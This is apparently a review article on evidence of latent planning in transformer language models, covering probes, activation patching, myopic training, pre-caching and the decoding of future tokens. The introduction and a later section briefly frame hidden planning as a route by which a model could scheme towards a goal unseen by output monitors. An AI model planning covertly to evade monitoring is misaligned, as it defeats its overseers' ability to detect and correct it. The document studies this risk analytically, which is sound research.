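# Evidence of internal lookahead and planning in transformer language models

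## What would count as planning in a model that predicts one token at a time?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until it gives high probability to whatever comes next in each passage. Nearly all language models today are transformers, which produce text one token, or small piece, at a time. Even so, researchers have found cases in which a transformer internally represents a later word, answer or chess move before producing it. In some of these cases, that representation changes what the model produces in between.

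Researchers call this latent, implicit or internal planning. It matters for AI safety because a model could use planning that never appears in its text to scheme, that is, to work towards a hidden goal, without alerting whoever monitors its output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives this as a reason to measure it. The published experiments that intervene inside a model cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and freely downloadable models with up to 70 billion parameters. They do not cover the strongest models of 2026.

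### How a transformer writes

Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The splits can be arbitrary. Ma and Rui (2026) point out in *Where's the Plan?* that the comma and line break after a line of verse form a single token in Qwen3 and Llama-3, two families of open models, but two separate tokens in Google's Gemma-3.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (8,192 of them in Llama-3.1-70B), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (80 in the same model). Each layer updates the vector at every position. One part of the layer, the MLP, works on each position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions by adding a weighted mix of what the earlier positions hold to the current one. A position can never draw on the tokens after it. An activation is the vector at one position after one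 layer.

A forward pass is a single run through all the layers and yields one new token, so an answer of fifty tokens takes fifty passes. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the next token's probabilities as softmax(Wh), where h is the final activation at the last position, W is a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program then picks either the most likely token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The next pass starts from the longer text.

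This arrangement allows for planning. The formula uses only the final activation at the last position, so the network's other activations can hold information unrelated to the next token. Because no position draws on later ones, the activations at a given token stay the same as the text grows, and attention can access them from every later position. If the network formed a representation of a rhyme word at the end of one line of verse, that representation would be available at every word of the next line.

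A network can use a concept that it never outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", although neither state's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

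Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) made a sceptical argument from the same architecture: a system that spends a constant amount of time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that this also applies to planning inside the activations. They reply that simpler, heuristic planning could still be possible, much as people with limited planning ability still prepare their sentences a few words ahead. The reply seems right for simple plans. A fixed amount of computation per token limits how much a model can search before it writes a word, but it does not stop the model from keeping one rhyme word ready for later.

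### Improvisation and planning

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model could arrive at such a line. A model that improvises chooses each token in turn and looks for a rhyme only at the last position, where "rabbit" and "habit" both fit. A model that plans settles on "rabbit" first, then picks the earlier words so that the line can end with it.

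Both routes can produce the same couplet, so the couplet does not show which one the model used. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) calls this behavioural underdetermination, meaning that a correct choice does not establish the process behind it. A definition of planning that distinguishes the two routes therefore has to refer to what happens inside the model.

Hanna and Ameisen offer one with two conditions. Suppose the model has read n tokens. It is engaged in latent planning if it holds a representation of some token or concept t that

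- causes it to output t at position n + k, with k greater than 1 (forward planning), and
- causes it to output a context that licenses t, meaning words that prepare the way for it (backward planning).

The requirement that k exceed 1 excludes the token at position n + 1, which every language model has to represent to predict it. The word "causes" excludes much earlier work, in which researchers extracted later tokens from activations and took this as planning.

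Later tokens can be predictable from a model's activations even when the model isn't planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, one could very likely use its activations at "4" to predict the 6, the 8 and the 10 correctly every time. These tokens are predictable because the sequence is regular. Each number is the previous one plus two, so the model doesn't need to represent 10 until it gets to 8. If a representation of 10 did exist earlier, erasing it would presumably change nothing. A model that always outputs the same token is also completely predictable without any planning.

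The other example that falls short of planning is a model completing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". At the word "Texas", the model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation might well stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This meets the forward condition, with k equal to 2. But the model would write "is" whether or not it represented the capital, so the representation does not cause "is", and the backward condition fails. The model has only looked up a fact a little early. In contrast, when a model writes "an" rather than "a" because the next word will be "accountant", the later word has affected the earlier one.

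The backward condition can be too strict, because a model could represent a later word that has no effect on the words before it. Results therefore depend on the choice of task. The word "is" fits before nearly every capital city, so it gives little evidence that the model has already chosen one, whereas an article has to agree with its noun. Dropping the condition would be worse, because every fact retrieved one word ahead of time would then count as a plan.

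The papers do not use the terms uniformly, so two teams could agree on what happens inside a model but disagree on whether it is planning. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as the creation of an early representation that encodes properties of a later token. They call planning successful only if the representation also causes the goal word and the words in between make that word more likely. Nainani and colleagues suppress a candidate representation while the model is predicting its next token, and they call it planning only if that next token changes, at least one token further along also changes, and the later word disappears from the output. If a representation determined the last word of a line but did not affect the rest, Hanna and Ameisen would count it as forward planning, while Nainani and colleagues would classify it as improvisation.

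### What the tools can show

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is an activation and W and b are the probe's own parameters. To test whether a model has information about its rhyme word before writing it, Ma and Rui had models complete 1,000 couplets, recorded the activation at the line break in each, and trained a probe to predict the model's eventual rhyme word from that activation. They then tested the probe on 200 more couplets. High accuracy means that the activation at the line break contains information about the rhyme that one matrix can extract.

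A high probe score does not mean that the model uses the information. Activations are a function of the prompt, so they carry traces of many things, and a flexible enough probe can work out the answer from those traces or memorise its training labels. The score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, such as a classifier that is given only the prompt or the overall frequency of each word. A poor score is also hard to interpret. As Sion notes, it shows only that the probe did not find the information in that setting, and the information may still be present.

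A model's activations can predict a later word even when changing those activations rarely changes the word. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence introducing an animal. Before the model wrote anything, a small probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals was coming. For Llama-3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases its animal did not change at all. They take this as evidence against planning, but note that the relevant information might be spread over several places.

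The overwriting step is called activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation at a chosen layer and position from one run into the other, and check whether the output moves towards that of the donor prompt. Ma and Rui used a first line ending in "fright" and a copy of it ending in "fear". When they patched the activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, the model ended its couplet with "appear". To check that the change did not come from merely disturbing the network, they also patched in a vector of zeros and an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These controls rarely or never produced the new rhyme, whereas the "fear" patch did so in up to 96% of samples in Gemma-3-27B.

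Even this clean result needs careful interpretation, because the patch was on the rhyme word itself. Patching that word in an early layer is little more than editing the prompt, and an improvising model that checks back at the end of the line would respond the same way. A patch at the line break is better evidence, since the break has no sound of its own and can affect the rhyme only if the model has stored information there. Ma and Rui therefore say that a position holds a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere, but they call it a causally active planning site only if patching it redirects the rhyme.

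Steering tests for the same causal effect, using an average instead of a single donor. Maar and colleagues took the mean activation over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the mean over lines that rhyme with "sick", multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the model's activation at one token while it generated the next line. They reason that if nothing at that token affected the later rhyme, changing the activation there could not shift the rhyme in a predictable direction. This is reasonable, but an inserted vector can push a model in ways that its own activations never do. Steering too strongly also produces nonsense. Nainani and colleagues do not classify those cases, or cases where the supposedly planned word is already in the prompt.

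Probes and patches don't show in readable form what else an activation contains. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network (a transcoder, in the main studies of planning) to reproduce part of the model's computation using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. Hanna and Ameisen used 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. If both have to do with rabbits, they call it a "rabbit" feature. They can then switch it off or amplify it and observe the resulting text.

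A feature's label describes what the feature responds to, and its role has to be established separately. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features behind a planned word seem to represent that word wherever it occurs, with no special version for planning. The auxiliary network is also an imperfect copy of the original model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat its diagrams as hypotheses to test by intervening on the original model.

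### Stronger senses of "plan"

A model could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions by choosing one rhyme word and writing towards it, without ever representing an alternative. Planning usually involves more than that, both in everyday speech and in the study of game-playing programs. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They studied a network that plays Sokoban rather than a language model. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They used probes to read off, square by square, where the network was going to push each box. In one level, the network first represented an obvious route,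 then dropped it as infeasible and settled on a longer one. In others, it extended the route forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. The network is searching, since it builds candidate routes, extends them and discards some.

Evidence that language models compare alternatives in this way is thinner. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's activations carry about a correct continuation that the model did not take. On a short path-finding task, the activations carried about 7.6 times as much information about the untaken correct branch as about an unrelated decoy. On a longer version, the ratio fell to about 1.45. The activations therefore carry some information about the untaken branch, but this might be just because the model represents the map, without having compared the branches.

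Sion tried to get further by decoding, in small symbolic environments, facts about the options that a model had not picked. The first probe scored 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline that had only the text and the model's choice. He later matched the environments in pairs so that certain shortcuts could do no better than chance, and the score was 0.521, against 0.5 for guessing. He does not conclude that the model lacks representations of those options. But even a successful probe would not have shown deliberation, which on his account means examining possible outcomes and selecting an action by comparing them.

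Another addition concerns the goal, which in the experiments on rhyme and grammar is itself a piece of text, either a word or a sound at the end of a line. The worry about scheming concerns goals outside the text, such as using text to get a reader to do something. A model might search through many possible endings for a poem without having a goal beyond the poem, or it might pursue an effect on its reader by habit, one token at a time, without any such search. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that to detect an outside goal, researchers would have to start from something broader than a single output token, such as the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to making a certain suggestion, and trace back what caused it. They add that little work so far has done this.

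## Does training on the next token reward preparation for later ones?

Training adjusts a language model according to how well it predicts each next token, but these adjustments also strengthen computations that only become useful later. In principle, then, a model can learn to prepare for later tokens as well as predict the next one. Researchers have measured how much preparation this produces in practice only in fairly small models.

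### How a later token can change an earlier computation

At each position j of a training passage, the model assigns a probability to the actual next token. The loss at that position, ℓⱼ, is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and large when the probability is near 0. The loss for the passage, L, is the sum of ℓⱼ over all positions. Each training step computes the gradient of L, which measures how L would change with a small change in each parameter, and then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L.

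A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. To separate the effects, imagine that each position i had its own copy, θᵢ, and that someone changed just that copy. The change would affect the prediction at position i. It would also affect the predictions at all later positions, because attention reads the activations at i from there. It could not affect earlier positions. The full gradient is therefore

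∇L = the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs of positions with j ≥ i.

If these terms are laid out in a grid, the diagonal terms (j = i) change the computation at position i to improve the prediction there, and the off-diagonal terms (j > i) change it to improve later predictions. A passage of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

Suppose that a couplet in the training text ends in "rabbit". When the model predicts that word, its attention can read the activation at the line break before the second line. If that activation had carried information about "rabbit" or its sound, the model might have given the word a higher probability. The off-diagonal term connecting the two positions then shifts the parameters so that the line break carries more of this information next time, even if the information doesn't help predict the first word of the new line.

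### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The existence of off-diagonal terms does not show that they matter much, because an activation that helps predict the next token can also help predict later ones. For example, recognizing that a passage is about a court case helps a model predict the next word and many of the words after it.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why features computed at one position help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the present prediction. With breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to serve later ones.

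To tell breadcrumbs from pre-caching, they devised myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal gradient terms. The model still reads the activations at earlier positions through attention, but training treats those activations as fixed numbers, so an error at position j cannot change how the model computes anything at an earlier position i. A model trained this way can follow breadcrumbs but has no incentive to pre-cache.

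Parameters θ̃ are myopic if they minimise the sum of ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ, where the earlier positions run on θ̃ and only the current position runs on θ. Given what the earlier positions supply, no change at the current position could then improve the current predictions. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model can reach. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches a myopic solution under certain conditions, including that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). Real transformer losses are not strongly convex, so the proof motivates myopic training but does not guarantee that it reaches a myopic solution.

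### Tasks that need preparation

Their first experiment uses an artificial task that is hard to solve without preparing. At each position n, the model reads a random number xₙ and the result of a biased coin toss. Usually it has to output xₙ, but with probability p it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers instead. The model therefore never needs sin(10xₙ) at position n, but may need it at any of the next ten positions.

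The model had only two layers. If each position computes its own sine in the first layer, the second layer only has to add up ten finished values. If none do, it has to compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers. Wu and colleagues trained models both ways on 30 million sequences of 64 positions. On their scale, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

| Loss after | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
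|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Ordinary training nearly solved the task, while myopic training made little progress. The ordinary model learned to compute each sine even at p = 0.01, when there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need it. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in its activation at position n after the first layer, and the sines of the previous ten numbers only after the second. The model must have computed these sines itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have practically no linear correlation and a linear probe could not have derived one from the other.

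The second task was multiplication of whole numbers with up to eight digits, written with the ones digit first. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 10 million examples and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Both kinds of training gave perfect accuracy when each number had up to three digits. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit number, accuracy was 99% after ordinary training and 26% after myopic training. For two eight-digit numbers, both models failed completely.

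They then padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten digits. The extra zeros are trivial to predict, so anything a model computes there can only be for later use. Longer padding improved the ordinary model and made the myopic one worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model does part of the multiplication while it processes the zeros, whereas the myopic model only has more irrelevant tokens to search through. If they are right, pre-caching partly gets around the fixed amount of computation per token, because a model can use easy tokens to work on hard ones.

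### Ordinary text, and the effect of size

These tasks show that next-token training can produce pre-caching when a task demands it. To test whether ordinary text does too, Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences, each cut to 64 tokens, from MS MARCO, a dataset drawn from web search. The average loss per token was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, so the ordinary model gave the right token a probability about 13% higher (as a geometric average). A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, without any incentive to prepare that text for later use.

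On samples from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the beginning of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but fell behind as the text grew longer. This is what one would expect if the ordinary model gives up a little early accuracy to predict later tokens better.

To measure that sacrifice, Wu and colleagues also trained a model only to predict the current token, letting it read the ordinary model's frozen activations for all earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They conclude that a model of this size mostly leaves breadcrumbs and pre-caches little.

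Wu and colleagues got a different result with larger models. They took eight models from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained the same way, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each further on 10 million sequences from the Pile, a large public text collection, with either ordinary or myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the two kinds of training grew with model size. They call the importance of pre-caching at the largest size "non-negligible".

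The Pythia result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one. All eight models had already been through ordinary training, because 10 million short sequences were not enough to train the larger ones from scratch. The experiment therefore measures the effect of continuing with myopic training on models that may already pre-cache. It could understate the importance of pre-caching if some of the old preparation survives, or overstate it if large models just need longer to adapt. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the test could not detect preparation for anything further away, such as the end of a story.

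The trend fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning becomes more common in larger Qwen-3 models. However, nobody seems to have published the myopic comparison for a model above 2.8 billion parameters, so the size of the difference in current models is unknown.

### Does preparing for later cost anything now?

A small myopia gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching. As Wu and colleagues point out, it is weak evidence about whether any particular model pre-caches. The gap would still be small if a model lost a lot of accuracy on current tokens by preparing for later ones, but gained slightly more accuracy on the later ones than it lost.

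In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) split the gradient in the same way and argue that the two parts compete because both act on the same activations. They built a transformer that processes each token in two steps. One step produces the activations that later positions read, and the other produces the prediction, which later positions can read only for a short while. This model had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters, and the gap in loss grew from 0.042 to 0.068.

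Part of that advantage comes from the extra step itself, since a control model that did both jobs in the extra step also beat the standard transformer. Separating the jobs improved on this control by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size, so combining them does hurt slightly, but the effect did not increase with scale. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference of 0.02 using another method, though the two experiments used different text and the match may be a coincidence.

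A model can also compute something it does not need yet without pre-caching it, through what Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns for one position will also run at others, where it may be useless. Rofin et al. tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than the squares that do.

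Rofin and colleagues traced this through training by splitting each update into parts. For the irrelevant squares, the part due to pre-caching had a positive effect (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05 on their measure), but the part due to circuit sharing had a larger one (2.93 to 9.91). Finding a seemingly useless feature with a probe therefore does not show whether the model prepared it for later or computes it everywhere by default. In their similar analysis of a pretrained language model, the features with the highest and lowest influence on later tokens tended to concern formal material such as code.

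Rofin and colleagues also confirmed that some tasks require pre-caching. In one, the model had to identify the token that most often followed the letter A in a random sequence. One layer marks every token that comes after an A, and the next layer counts the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next token when the model makes them, and models with myopic training never learned the task.

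### Why pre-caching and planning are different things

Pre-caching overlaps only partly with planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. For example, a sine stored for later use is pre-cached, but it does not represent a later output or change the tokens the model generates in between.

Planning can also occur without pre-caching. Suppose a model reads "Someone who handles financial records is", represents "accountant", and immediately uses that representation to choose "an" over "a". The diagonal terms alone reward this, so a model could learn it under myopic training. A rhyme is a better candidate for pre-caching, because the first words of a new line usually depend very little on its last word.

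Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything such a model computes would serve the next prediction. Myopia would rule out some hidden preparation, such as the work done on padding zeros, but a myopic model could still represent a later word because the word helps it choose the current one.

### Teacher forcing weakens the incentive

The off-diagonal terms only have an effect when a later prediction has room to improve. Ordinary training often leaves little room because it uses teacher forcing, in which the model always reads the true text up to the current position, never its own earlier guesses. By the time it has to predict "rabbit", it has already read "His hunger was like a starving", words that the poet chose to lead up to the rhyme, so a model that prepared nothing can still make a good guess. The model also never has to finish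 a line that it has begun badly. Because the text is already fixed, training gives no credit for influencing what comes next, which bears on whether a predictor would try to shape the world.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small task on which next-token training fails completely. The model reads a description of a graph in which several separate paths lead out from a start node. It is also given an end node and has to write out the path from start to end. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to work out which path leads to the right end. After that, it can look up the node that follows the previous one.

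Teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous node, so the model can get every later step right by learning the look-up, without solving the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people. The model then learns nothing about finding the path from the later steps, and the loss on the first node alone is too weak a signal. When the model writes a path by itself, it can choose the wrong first node and follow the wrong path to its end. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this as a cascade of errors caused by the mismatch between training on correct earlier tokens and generating from the model's own.

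A standard transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network, both failed the task in this way. To check the explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to predict the path without showing them its earlier nodes. The look-up no longer worked, and the models learned to predict the first node. This remedy may not be dependable, though. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that a related method, which also hides earlier answer tokens from the model, did not work consistently.

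The failure doesn't contradict the gradient argument. The loss on the first node is a diagonal term, and reducing it required a search through the graph. Training therefore rewarded looking ahead, but the signal was too weak for the model to learn how. Teacher forcing doesn't always prevent models from learning to look ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compares training on the next token with training on several tokens at once. On a long path-finding task, both kinds of model carried a lot of information about distant steps before writing anything, while on text from an artificial grammar the information declined steadily with distance. The study measures this information, not whether the models use it, but it suggests that how far ahead they prepare depends on the task.

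Reinforcement learning might encourage planning more than next-token training does. The model writes a whole answer, receives a score for it, and becomes more or less likely to write similar answers. If an early token commits it to a bad ending, the low score makes that token less likely too, which never happens when the model only reads text that turned out well. This is a hypothesis, since none of the experiments described here include reinforcement learning. The Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments had also been through instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), so next-token training may not be the only source of their planning.

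### Training a model to look ahead

Researchers can also find out what ordinary training misses by training models to look ahead and measuring the improvement. The simplest method trains the model to predict several tokens at once, but Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues report that this mostly captures short-range dependencies. They propose training models to predict a compact summary of the text further ahead.

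In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) went further and changed how the model produces a token. At chosen positions, the model feeds its final activation back in as if it were a new token, and repeats this for a set number of steps before writing the next token. Training pushes the first of these hidden steps to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after it, and so on. The hidden steps can all read one another, so predictions about later tokens can change the model's choice of the next one.

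Sudoku shows why preparing for later tokens could help. In a small puzzle with the numbers 1 to 4, the first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3, based on its own row and column. If a later cell in the same row can only be 3, the first has to be 1. A model that fills in the cells in order has to account for the later cell before it fills in the first.

Noci and colleagues compared their method with standard next-token training and with a model that had the same number of extra "pause" tokens to compute on but wasn't trained to predict ahead. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

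| Task | Standard training | Pause tokens | Lookahead training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA (multi-step logic questions) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The full-size Sudoku result is the most informative, because extra tokens alone brought no improvement while lookahead training nearly tripled accuracy. Next-token training had therefore not taught these models an ability that the same kind of network can learn. But the gain on mazes was only three points, and even the improved model got almost two-thirds of the large Sudokus wrong.

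Some of the improvement may be due to longer chains of computation and not to the training on future tokens. Feeding activations back in gives the model several passes through its layers, one after another, whereas pause tokens only add positions to a single pass. These are also small puzzles, in which a later cell strictly determines an earlier one. Ordinary prose rarely has such tight constraints, so the benefit there could be much smaller.

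## Can later words be read from a model's activations before it writes them?

The training experiments show that a language model can learn to prepare for later tokens, but they don't show what a particular trained model has prepared. A more direct approach is to try to predict from one of the model's activations what it will write several words later. Several teams have done this with some success. Some of them took this as evidence of planning, and others have disputed it.

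### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single activation contains enough information to predict tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, which is small and old by 2026 standards. Given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The activation at "in" has to lead to the next token, "New", and they tested whether it also contains "York".

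Pal and colleagues first tried linear models. One converted the activation at "in" directly into a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. Another used that activation to estimate GPT-J's final activation one or more tokens later, then used GPT-J's own output matrix to turn the estimate into a token. They trained a separate model for each layer and number of tokens ahead, on 100,000 tokens from the Pile.

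They then ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and overwrote the activation at its last token with the one from "in". If GPT-J then wrote "New York City", the transplanted activation must have carried that information. Prompts written by hand worked worse than the linear models for most kinds of token. They therefore replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors and trained those vectors, leaving GPT-J unchanged, so that the second run would predict the same tokens as the original.

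The paper's best-known result comes from this trained prompt. Using the activation from the best layer, the method's top prediction for the token after next matched the token GPT-J itself produced at over 48% of 1,000 test positions. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, was right 20.1% of the time. The trained prompt did best with activations from the middle layers, and its accuracy peaked at layer 14. At that layer, the linear models were right between 12% and 29% of the time, depending on the kind of token.

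Pal and colleagues measured the 48% only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. In their formulas for the transplant, the second run also receives the tokens in between, so "New" is already in its input when it has to produce "York". Some of the accuracy must therefore come from GPT-J's general knowledge of which words follow which, although the bigram baseline accounts for part of that. Accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Accuracy on names of several tokens was slightly lower, at 44%, so fixed names do not explain the result.

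Transplants and the patching experiments on rhymes are both interventions, but they answer different questions. A transplant shows that an activation can steer a run that has no other relevant information. In the original run, GPT-J can also read "Madison Square Garden" when it reaches "York", so it might produce the same word without using anything it stored at "in".

### The topic of the next paragraph

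*Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to whole paragraphs. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to write a paragraph on one topic and then a paragraph on another, and collected 1,000 texts on 20 pairs of topics. The blank line between the two paragraphs is a single token. They copied that token's activations at every layer into a fresh run of the model that had read only a blank line, and let it continue writing.

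They used a separate model to turn each text into a vector and calculated the cosine distance between vectors, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. Without the transplant, the fresh run's text was on average 0.973 away from the original second paragraph. With it, the distance was only 0.214. But copying the final layer also reveals the first word of the new paragraph, which may be enough to reveal the topic. To test this, they gave some untouched runs the first one or two tokens of the original paragraph as a hint. The distance fell to 0.616 with one token and 0.303 with two, so the transplanted activations at the blank line brought the text slightly closer to the original than a two-token hint did.

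In informal trials with more complicated topics, the information was incomplete. For example, when the topic was alternative energy storage, the text from the fresh run covered alternative energy in general but left out storage.

The prompt in this experiment named both topics, so at the blank line the model only had to look up the next one in its instructions. The result shows that the model retrieves the next topic at that point, but not that it chooses a topic in advance.

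In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) used more varied text. They collected up to a million responses by Llama-3.2-3B to writing prompts, and tried to reconstruct each paragraph from the activations at the blank line before it. One method was the transplant, and the other trained a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate network could turn into text. They scored each reconstruction by its cosine similarity to the real paragraph, where higher is better.

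| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank line only | 0.20 |
| Transplanted activations | 0.43 |
| Blank line and the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text, with the paragraph written again | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as useful as seeing five tokens of the paragraph. They revealed much more about its subject than its details. Another language model rated 76% of the linear map's paragraphs as on a related subject or closer, compared with 4% for the blank line alone. Only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared a moderate amount of detail with the original. The transplant got the subject right less often (43%) but the details more often (15%).

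Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to predict an outline of the whole response from the activations at the end of the prompt. They recovered the general subject in just over half of cases, but little of the detail. They suggest that a model this small may not plan at the scale of an outline, though a linear map could also have missed such a plan.

A further experiment tested when information about the next paragraph appears in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers transplanted activations from each of the ten tokens before and after the blank line into a new run. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the resulting text had a similarity to the second topic of 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is fairly myopic and plans a paragraph just as the paragraph begins. The method may make the model look more myopic than it is. If the activation comes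 from the middle of a sentence, the new run will probably continue that sentence, so a topic stored for later might never appear in its text.

*ParaScopes* defines planning as the presence of decodable information about text the model has not written yet. This definition is easy to test but much weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's, because it does not require the information to have any effect. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a complex enough probe could infer plans that aren't there, and they leave open how much the signals they found affect the model's output.

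### Properties of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a model has planned at least part of its response as soon as it has read the prompt. They tested this by trying to predict six properties of the response from the activations at the end of the prompt.

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe had to predict |
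|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow a general instruction | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to eight |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | Which of four common animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | Which of five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a difficult question, then choose an option | Whether the choice was correct |
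| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then agree or express doubt | Whether this matched the truth of the statement |

The main experiments used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version further trained to follow instructions. The models always output their most likely next token, so each prompt had one response. Dong and colleagues recorded the activations and the property, then trained a probe with one hidden layer on 60% of the examples. They used another 20% to choose the best layer and probe size, and tested on the rest. They discarded responses in which the animal or answer came right at the start, since a probe could get those right from information about the next token alone.

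All four classification probes beat random guessing, for both base and instruction-tuned models. With equally common classes, guessing would score 25% on the animals, 20% on the five options and 50% on the last two properties. Predicted response lengths and numbers of reasoning steps correlated strongly with the true values in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. Probes trained on one dataset also worked, though less well, on another dataset for the same task.

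The probes predicted length and number of steps best from the middle layers, and the animal and the multiple-choice answer best from later ones. They predicted whether an answer would be correct about equally well from nearly every layer after the first few. For all of these properties, accuracy stopped improving before the probes' hidden layer reached 128 units, so small probes were enough.

To test the effect of model size, Dong and colleagues probed ten instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for response length and choice of animal. They left out answer confidence and factual consistency because the large models gave too few wrong answers. Within each of the four model families, larger models gave better predictions, but a larger model from one family did not necessarily beat a smaller one from another. Better predictions need not mean more planning, because larger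 models usually have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more inputs.

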